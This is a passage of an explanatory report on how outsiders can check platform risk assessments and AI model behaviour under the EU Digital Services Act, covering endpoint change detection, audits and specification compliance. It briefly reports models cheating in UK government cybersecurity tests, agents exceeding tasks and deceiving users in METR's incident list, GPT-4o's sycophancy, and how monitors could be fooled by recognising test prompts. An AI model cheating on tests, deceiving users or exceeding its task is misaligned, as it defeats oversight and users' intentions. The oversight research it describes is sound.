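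The law can also change the reports without any change in the service. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their own practices with them. Snapchat's 2026 report added the risks that children under 13 will get onto the platform and that criminals will recruit children there. Scott and Jahangir link these additions to what the EU now expects of companies, so the problems may be much older than a comparison with the 2025 report would suggest.

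The EU's Digital Services Act covers more of the system people use than California's SB 53 or the EU's code of practice for AI models. Those focus on trained models, while Article 34 of the act covers the whole service and any related systems, as well as users' mental well-being. Its weakness is that the company initially decides what belongs to its service.

### Three rounds of reports

Civil society groups have followed the reports closely and found little improvement. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers the 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It focuses on fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. The reports became better organised. Most of the first ones had no section on fundamental rights, but by the third round only YouTube's lacked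 one. However, ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in content, although each report ran to more than 100 pages.

Its main criticism is that companies publish ratings without explaining how they arrived at them. X, for instance, sorts risks into three tiers but doesn't disclose the criteria for each. If X moved a risk from the top tier to the middle one, readers couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen or X had changed its criteria.

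Where companies do give figures, these often support much less than the companies claim. X calls its measures against illegal content "robust and proactive", but the only number it offers is for a label that limits how widely a post spreads. Users appealed about 2% of these labels between July 2024 and June 2025, and X overturned 1% of those appealed, which it takes to mean that the labels are about 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that would be 200 appeals and two reversals. If 1,000 of the 9,800 labels that nobody appealed were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 90%, but X would still report about 99%.

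The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, compared the sets published in late 2024 and late 2025. The two groups, Liberties and EPD for short, looked only at risks to elections and public debate. They rated five companies on whether they:

- examined how their own design creates risks;
- took a broad view of public debate;
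- gave enough information to judge whether their measures work;
- explained who does the work and how outside advice affected it.

No company scored above the middle of a five-point scale in any category. Meta scored "very weak" for evidence that its measures work, and Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X scored "weak". None of the five published baselines or measurable outcomes. Liberties and EPD concluded that the second set showed no substantive change in how companies deal with these risks.

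Liberties and EPD's verdict is an informed judgement about two sets of documents rather than a measurement of the difference between them. They scored only the second set and described the first in general terms, so readers can't check how much each company's reporting changed. LinkedIn was also new to their review in the second year.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group published an initial analysis of the first round of assessments in March 2025. ECNL is a member and its review informed the group's, so their findings aren't independent. All these organisations also campaign for stronger digital rights. They read the public versions of the assessments, so some of the missing metrics may be in passages that the companies removed. That would weaken their criticism of the assessments, but the public still couldn't use those metrics to tell whether a platform has changed.

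### TikTok's For You feed

TikTok's recommender system is a good test of what an ordinary reader can learn. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined what TikTok wrote about "rabbit holes" in its 2025 assessment. A rabbit hole forms when the feed keeps recommending similar videos to someone who has watched a few. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content". An hour of videos about sadness or body image may do damage even if each one would be harmless alone and breaks no rule.

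The left column below lists the relevant statements from 2025, and the right column lists what a reader could learn about the feed from the equivalent statement in the next year's report.

| TikTok's 2025 assessment | What a comparison with the next year could show |
|---|---|
| Repeated recommendations can narrow what people see and harm their well-being | Whether TikTok still recognises the risk |
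| "Dispersion models" avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes | Whether TikTok still uses these models, but not how much repetition they allow |
| TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information" | Nothing about the feed, since the limit can move while the sentence stays the same |
| The risk is "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them | Only a change large enough to move the rating of a whole category |
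| TikTok removed videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges | How many it removed, but not how often it repeats permitted videos |
| A number of people used its well-being tools | How popular the tools are, but not whether they changed what people saw |

The ratings are particularly uninformative because TikTok gives a single set to all "Online Engagement Risks", which include rabbit holes, spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous challenges. Suppose TikTok cut the share of teenagers' sessions in which the feed shows at least ten videos in a row about sadness from 4% to 2%. The overall rating could easily stay at "Medium" despite this large improvement, and it could also stay there if the share instead rose to 8%.

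Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the removal figures, which count forbidden videos, are no evidence of whether dispersion works. The premise that the company counts the behaviour in question therefore fails here. One useful figure would be the share of sessions in which someone gets a long run of similar videos on a sensitive theme, which TikTok could calculate from its own logs.

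The 2026 report does include a new count of the videos TikTok labelled as AI-generated, which was 75.7 million in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them labelled automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If the next count is higher, people may have posted more such videos or TikTok may have caught a larger share. In either case, readers will not know the effect on what the feed recommends.

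In November 2026 the European Commission took a similar view of TikTok's work in its preliminary findings, faulting both the company's assessment of rabbit holes and its safeguards (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials acknowledged TikTok had identified some of the issues itself but said it had not analysed them properly. TikTok can still contest the findings.

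### Figures the companies already had

Evidence from American courts suggests that companies leave out such figures even when they have them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute paper, compares Meta's and TikTok's 2025 assessments with internal documents released in lawsuits over harm to minors.

In their European assessments, both companies list tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break among their safeguards. The internal documents show how little some of these tools did:

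- Often fewer than 2% of minors used them.
- Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder.
- TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

Each company had also classified millions of American minors as having "problematic" or "objectively harmful" patterns of use. Little of this kind of data appears in the European assessments.

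These documents warrant some caution because lawyers for the school districts and families suing the companies released many of them, and lawyers pick documents that help their case. The figures are also American, while the assessments concern the EU. But the documents are strong evidence that both companies could measure whether their safeguards worked.

ECNL found that TikTok presents its proactive removals as a "positive indicator" of how well its moderation works on ten separate pages of its 2025 assessment. Like Meta's proactive rate, this figure excludes all the harmful content that the company never found. TikTok repeated a figure that made its safeguards look effective and omitted internal evidence that some of them barely affected anyone. The duty to publish a report therefore doesn't stop a company from choosing flattering numbers.

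### Grok on X

An assessment can also leave out an entire AI system. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could use Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X.

Vergnolle found that none of three annual assessments from X mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X might dispute this, and no regulator or court has settled it yet.

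X had gained a tool that could produce illegal images on request, a major change for a social network, but the annual assessments did not show it. A compulsory report that mentions no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, much like a voluntary one, if the company can decide that a system is outside the report's scope.

The quality of the writing was no guide either. Liberties and EPD had praised X's 2025 report as very well structured and thought it acknowledged some risks to public debate more clearly than competitors' reports did.

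As a safeguard for such cases, the act requires an assessment before a platform deploys a critical new function. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation on January 26, 2026 into whether X carried out such an assessment for Grok and sent it to the Commission before deployment, and whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks. On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems.

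The Grok case was still unresolved on December 3, 2026, and the act sets no deadline for resolving it. The Commission took about 19 months from opening proceedings against the shopping platform Temu to fining it. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come around August 2027.

X's 2026 assessment does discuss the subject. Scott and Jahangir found that X accepts that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere and then posted on X. The scandal and the investigation may have prompted X to add the topic. Readers can still learn little from the passage about whether Grok itself became safer.

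### What regulators can do with the reports

Companies write these reports for the Commission as well as the public, so judging them by what the public can learn is somewhat unfair. The Commission gets the unredacted text. It can also ask for the supporting documents, which companies must keep for at least three years, and demand further information. A sentence too vague to help a journalist can therefore still lead the Commission to investigate.

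In the Temu case, the Commission compared the company's 2024 assessment with test purchases made on the site by an independent organisation. Temu had based the assessment on general information about risks in online shopping rather than evidence about its own site. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often people in the EU would come across illegal products, and had not properly assessed how its recommender systems could spread them.

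The Commission fined Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, which gives other companies a reason to take theirs seriously. Temu rejected the decision, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. The main evidence about Temu's products, however, came from test purchases and from customs and safety authorities. Somebody who had read only the company's assessment would have thought the site safer than it was.

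A series of reports can also help the European Commission show that a company failed to act. On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission noted that Meta had identified this risk in its first four annual assessments and that the risk had remained largely unchanged. Those assessments would make it hard for Meta to argue that it hadn't known. Meta can reply before the Commission decides.

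Enforcement gives companies mixed incentives. Temu was fined for underestimating a risk, which encourages companies to be frank. But the case against Meta treats Meta's repeated acknowledgement of a risk as a sign that it failed to learn. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover might decide it is safest to mention every risk and quantify none of them. Many of the reports ECNL reviewed look much like this, although that might also be because measuring is hard or because nobody told the companies what to measure.

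Regulators have so far given companies little guidance on that. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of the risks that companies and outside groups report. The first edition, from November 2025, included some unflattering material from the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that X reported that abuse on its platform led some users to censor themselves.

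Liberties and EPD objected that the first overview catalogued companies' safeguards without judging whether they worked. They worried that companies might conclude from this that small procedural improvements would be enough. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, also argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on detailed work by academics and civil society.

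The second overview, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), drew on the published reports of 25 services. The Board still does not call any safeguard "best" or even "good" practice, though it intends to identify best practices in later editions. It also says the overview is neither legal guidance nor an evaluation of anyone's compliance. The Board's caution is understandable while the Commission is investigating several of the same companies, but it leaves those writing next year's reports without a common standard.

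### A common form for content moderation figures

The EU has gone further with the separate reports on content moderation. Companies have had to collect their figures in a common format since July 2025, and they published the first such reports in early 2026. The template fixes the categories and reporting periods, so readers can compare one company's removals with another's or with its own from six months earlier. The new figures are not directly comparable with those in older reports, though, because each company previously used its own categories.

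ECNL's examples from the first half of 2025, just before the change, show why readers need more than matching tables. YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357, or 51%. TikTok received roughly 3 million complaints and reinstated about 1.3 million items, or 43%. Yet it reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. ECNL criticised both companies for not discussing these high reversal rates in their risk assessments.

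TikTok's two figures could both be right. Suppose its software removes 10,000 videos and gets 200 wrong, which makes it 98% accurate. If 465 people complain, including all 200 whose videos it wrongly removed, TikTok will reverse 43% of the decisions they complained about. (ECNL also points out that it doesn't know how many of the disputed removals were automatic.)

Now suppose TikTok makes complaining easier, and 800 people complain about the same 10,000 removals. The share of contested removals it reverses falls to 25%, although its software has made the same mistakes. A common template would put both percentages in the same row of two successive reports, where the fall would look like an improvement. Readers would still need to know who complained and why.

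The risk assessments have no equivalent template. Liberties and EPD thought the variety of formats was understandable in the first round, because a rigid template could have concealed unanticipated problems, but they found that the variety made the reports hard to compare. They now want the Commission to set some core indicators, and ECNL wants it to state what data companies should disclose. Companies could report a few fixed measures every year, such as how often a feed shows long runs of similar videos, and still describe other risks in their own way.

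### ChatGPT's first assessment

The same questions will soon arise for ChatGPT, whose extra duties as a designated search engine begin in January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's effects on matters such as elections, minors and users' mental well-being.

How much of ChatGPT the assessment covers may depend on Vergnolle's argument about Grok. OpenAI could try to confine its assessment to the search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the ordinary chat function as a "related system", which would bring it within the assessment. They also argue that even an assessment of search has to consider how the underlying model selects and presents information. A ruling that X should have included Grok in its own assessment would make it harder for OpenAI to defend a narrow reading.

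The duty would probably not have led OpenAI to assess its sycophantic update to GPT-4o before releasing it in April 2025. The act requires an assessment before launch only for functions likely to have a critical impact. OpenAI thought the update was subtle, and it changed the chatbot's manner without adding a function. A yearly assessment that covered the chat function should still discuss the flattery, because flattery that encourages delusions is relevant to mental well-being.

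The public would also have waited a long time to read about it. The first group of services published their assessments about 15 months after their duties began. If OpenAI takes as long, ChatGPT's first assessment will come out around the end of March 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months, so by then most people may well be using models that the assessment doesn't describe.

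## How outsiders can check a report

A late or selective report does less harm if outsiders can measure the system themselves. They can ask it the same questions repeatedly, replay public conversations, test it or review the company's tests, and study the company's data. These checks need very different amounts of cooperation from the company.

### Asking the same questions again

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the best-known early attempt at an outside check. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users took this as confirmation that OpenAI had made the model worse.

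Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test made only of primes can't distinguish a model that can identify primes from one that calls every number prime. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was checking for divisors, so the change was in the default guess.

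Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a smaller drop than before. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it did about as well as chance. The March score could come from looking only at the last digit. The new composites were random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called numbers with those endings composite and the rest prime would also score about 84%. (Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by excluding numbers with small factors.) Even the revised test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability.

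"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" gives good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed between March and June 2023. The prompt asked the model to think step by step about whether a number was prime, which the March version did and the June version didn't. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that such a change can break a product built on the model even if the model still has the ability.

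The study also compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time, so it measured the effect of an announced update and couldn't have detected an unannounced one.

### Detecting silent changes

Newer methods test for any change at an endpoint, the address where a company serves a model to developers. They compare the model's output with its earlier output or with the output of a trusted copy, so they don't need questions with right answers.

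*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared Meta's original Llama models, which anyone can download, with the versions that other companies were selling access to. With an average of ten replies to each prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a deliberate alteration, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from Meta's originals. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of GPT-6 or Claude, so outsiders have to compare those models' current replies with earlier ones.

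Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do that. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some endpoints reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers wobble slightly from one request to the next even when the model is the same, so the method needs a statistical test:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" several times and record the log probabilities for the first token of each reply.
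2. Do the same later.
3. Average the log probability of each token on each occasion.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
5. Mix the records from both occasions, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.

If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its S should be typical of random splits. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S at least as large as the real split's, the p-value is 0.003, and the endpoint has very probably changed.

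The team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. A test using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the method's clear advantage is cost. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 per endpoint, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

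Running a test every hour creates a new problem. At the usual 5% threshold, an endpoint that never changed would still set off about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule for live monitoring, which required S to jump at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this differently, using statistics that accumulate evidence and remain valid however often someone looks.)

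Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to confirm the changes. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

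In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, revealed log probabilities. Their method for detecting changes doesn't need log probabilities. Instead, they search for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness turned down to the minimum, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it gives the same token every time.

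Suppose a monitor has five prompts, each of which a model answers with one of two equally likely tokens, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but it does so on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. A model that has changed so that it always answers each prompt with the same token gives three identical answers to all five prompts in every check.

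In controlled tests, this method scored 0.90 on the same scale as the 91.5% above, and 0.87 when the only change was one extra training step. The team then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

### From an alarm to a change in behaviour

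These methods are very good at detecting that something changed, but they give almost no information about what changed. A new chip, a rewritten instruction and a more sycophantic model can all trigger the same alert. For someone checking a company's report, an alert is mainly a reason to properly test the behaviour they care about.

The alarms can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' test to a mixture of two models. When a fifth of the replies came from a substitute, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an unchanged model. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected less than a fifth of requests. A company could also recognise the monitoring prompts and serve them from the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues think that getting caught would damage its reputation more than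 an undisclosed update would.

Monitors test the developer interface, but most people use the chatbot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the seven providers that offer both discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running, so a monitor's results may not apply to the chatbot. Monitors also miss faults confined to one product, such as the Claude Code problems of spring 2026.

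Companies could help by labelling each reply with the configuration that produced it, and OpenAI tried this with a field called the system fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The most stable name, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different values. Another dated snapshot, from August 2024, returned 129, although Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its output in the second half of 2025. The two studies cover different periods, but the most likely explanation is that most new fingerprints reflect server changes that barely affect what the model writes. A label that changes this often doesn't help an auditor tell when the model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

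To learn whether a behaviour has changed, someone has to measure it twice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) did this for bias. It asked models to decide how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same while varying the founder's name and university. It ran the test in September 2025 and again a year later on the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, with 5,400 requests each time.

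Taken together, the study's nine measured effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a smaller advantage for French names disappeared. A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same elite advantage as the September 2026 run, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But no single effect passed the strictest test, and Facchini formed the hypothesis after collecting the data. The result is a reason to doubt that a dated model name guarantees fixed behaviour, though it does not prove that this snapshot changed.

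Facchini tested four models in 2025. By the following September, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the same service, so only GPT-4.1 could be tested again. Outsiders can check whether behaviour has changed only if the old system is still available or somebody saved its answers.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses a new model to replay recent private conversations, which outsiders can't get. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection would work instead. They used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for agreeing to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

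The two OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five of the company's recent models write a new final reply to each. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rates with those in real traffic, which they estimated from about 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could use WildChat to tell a common failure from a very rare one, even though its conversations were two to three years old.

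Detecting a change is harder, because even the largest changes among the behaviours OpenAI tracked from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 were only about threefold, which is no bigger than the typical error. The method can still work if it is wrong in the same way for both models. If the WildChat estimate of emotional reliance is three times too high for both, the ratio between them is still right. Sheahan and Carroll found that this happens to some extent. When they ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

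Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, than in the other categories. With errors of that size, an ordinary average over all 19 categories would be at least 12, so the headline figure of three presumably comes from an average that gives large errors less weight. WildChat predates most use of agents, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

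Outsiders can repeat the first half of this study by running WildChat through a model they have access to, but only OpenAI could compare the results with what happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's runs also included the product's safeguards, which outsiders using the API may not get. The threefold figure describes particular models in a particular period. The error could grow if people start using chatbots differently, and only the company would know. No other developer has a published figure of this kind, so outsiders who test Claude or Gemini on WildChat have to guess how far their results are from what happens in actual use.

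The method is more immediately useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of the prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety audits. Although the two tests are very different, they ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may be lenient towards other OpenAI models.

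### Independent tests and reviews

Government institutes run their own tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. The institute used another model to review each attempt, and it treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

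Every model cheated, but that reveals little about how often each one does. A model that cheated in only 1% of runs would have a better than 99% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs. Whether a model has ever misbehaved therefore depends heavily on how many times it was tested, and only the rate can show whether its behaviour has improved.

The company usually decides what access testers get, and that access limits what they can find. Anyone who pays for an account can test a released model, subject to the terms of service. At six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, those terms either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a ban on competing uses, and press reports described benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns.

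Outsiders need a separate agreement with the company to test a model before release, to test it without its safeguards, or to see its full written reasoning. Seeing the reasoning matters much more for some failures than for others. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts. These agreements give the company some influence over timing, and a tester who depends on early access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

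Anyone can review a system card without permission. Simula and cheema, for example, based their criticisms of Anthropic's cards on published documents. A careful reader can find a conclusion that doesn't follow, a test that was dropped since the last card, or two figures that conflict. But a reviewer can't spot a plausible number that is wrong, or a bad result that the company left out of every document. Reviewers also focus mostly on the companies that publish the most, so a developer can avoid this kind of criticism by not publishing a card.

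Reviewers can compare a card with public records of incidents. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has collected 44 cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. These cases show what agents can do outside a test, but not how often they do it, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. A longer list next year could simply be the result of more use or more reporting.

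### Data access under Article 40

The Digital Services Act limits platforms' control over who can access their data. Article 40 requires very large platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on the service, such as posts and their view counts. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data.

Researchers who want a company's data apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must be about systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an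 alternative.

This could fill some of the gaps in the yearly risk assessments. A researcher could ask TikTok how often its feed shows someone a long run of videos about sadness, and ask for the same figure for several past months. The researcher, not the company, would choose the measure, and would have to publish the result whatever it was.

The early results have mostly been enforcement actions. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These disputes concern the easier half of the article, which covers data that is already public.

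ChatGPT's designation should eventually bring it under the same rules. If regulators decide that the ordinary chat function is covered, researchers might then be able to make the comparison with private traffic that only OpenAI could make for WildChat. Chatbot conversations are far more private than public posts, so researchers are more likely to get aggregate figures than transcripts.

### The 2020 Facebook feed experiment

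Access to internal data doesn't guarantee that researchers will learn about every relevant change. The clearest example is an experiment that Meta ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

From late September to late December 2020, some consenting Facebook users saw a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. A control group kept the usual feed, which Facebook's algorithm ranks. The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. It had no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation and doesn't polarise them.

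The project had unusually strong protections. The academics registered their plans in advance, took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the text. But Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor the project brought in as an observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues published a critique in *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Facebook had introduced temporary "break glass" measures around the election, partly to slow false claims of voter fraud. These emergency changes fell in the middle of the experiment, and the 2023 paper hadn't accounted for them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of misinformation in people's feeds had fallen by at least 24%. The control group had therefore spent much of the study with a stricter algorithm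 than usual.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy sources normally account for 3.0% of what people see in the ranked feed and 3.2% in the chronological one, which is about 7% more. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, to about 2.3%, and don't change the chronological feed's, an experiment run then would show about 40% more in the chronological feed. That result would be correct for Facebook with the emergency measures in place, but not for Facebook as it normally runs.

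Guess and colleagues defended their study in a reply. Their case is reasonable, because random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the weeks when it ran, and they had presented it as a study of one election campaign. The critique also doesn't show that the result would have reversed in a normal period. That depends on how large the gap was and whether the measures affected both feeds. In Meta's defence, it had talked publicly about temporary election measures in November 2020.

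In a way, the case is more troubling because nobody needed to hide anything for readers to be misled. The researchers had exceptional access and the company had announced at least some of the changes, yet the published paper gave readers no way to tell that the ranked feed was temporarily different. A dated log of changes to the feed, published with the data, would have made the overlap between the changes and the study hard to miss.

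### Audits of AI developers

An auditor of a chatbot faces a similar problem, because the model may change after the audit. New York City requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Facchini argues that a change to the model, rather than a date on the calendar, should trigger a new audit. The developer would have to announce such changes and name the exact model version in every reply.

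Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- If a change moves the model's abilities or refusals past a set threshold, the developer must repeat its full safety evaluation.
- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the developer must update its documentation.
- If the developer changes a component around the model, such as the system instructions, a filter or the router, it must log the change publicly within a fixed time.

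The last would cover most of the changes that California's law and the EU code leave out. The thresholds are only illustrative so far, and developers might learn to keep responses to the fixed prompts stable while behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified testers a secret set. They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing, provided they explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

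An auditor also needs to know that the audited system is the one people are using. None of the nine providers currently gives outsiders a way to confirm this, although seven publish numerical safety results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking", while developers use dated names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't connect the two.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a technical solution called attestation. The company runs the model on secure hardware that signs each reply with a key tied to the exact model and settings. If either changes, the signature no longer matches the audited version. A company can fool a monitor by recognising its test prompts, but it can't fool attestation this way. However, attestation is expensive, needs the company's cooperation, and fails if the company controls the whole signing process. It also establishes only which system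 replied, so an auditor still has to find out how that system behaves.

### Evidence that models follow their specifications

Outsiders also need a standard to check behaviour against. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided one by publishing model specifications, which describe how their models are supposed to behave. Chan, of the research centre GovAI, proposes that developers regularly publish evidence of whether their models comply with these specifications.

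For every behaviour in the specification, the developer would either give a test result in the system card or explain why there isn't one. OpenAI's specification divides honesty into parts such as not lying and expressing uncertainty, and each part would get its own result. After release, the developer would keep measuring and publish the results. It would also keep a list of serious violations, saying how it investigated each one and what it changed.

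This would help with selective disclosure because the specification fixes the list of topics before anyone runs the tests, so readers would notice a missing result. If OpenAI's specification told models not to flatter people and its card had no entry for flattery, readers in April 2025 could have seen that nobody had tested for it. The company could still choose an easy test, so the proposal does more to control which behaviours appear in the report than how the developer measures them.

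Chan also wants developers to describe how they make models comply, for example by naming an employee who is responsible or protecting staff who report serious violations. One suggestion is attestation for the system instructions, which would let outsiders verify that the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, such a check would have exposed the mismatch between Grok's instructions on GitHub and the ones that were live.

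The figures could be hard to interpret. A rise from 95% to 98% compliance might reflect a better model or easier cases, and a low score might only mean that the behaviour is hard to train. No company would list a secret loyalty to its owners in its specification, so a perfect score couldn't rule one out. Chan also worries that publishing compliance figures could make the specifications worse. A developer that expects a poor score on a clear promise can make the promise vaguer or drop it, and the next report will then show better compliance even though the model behaves as before.
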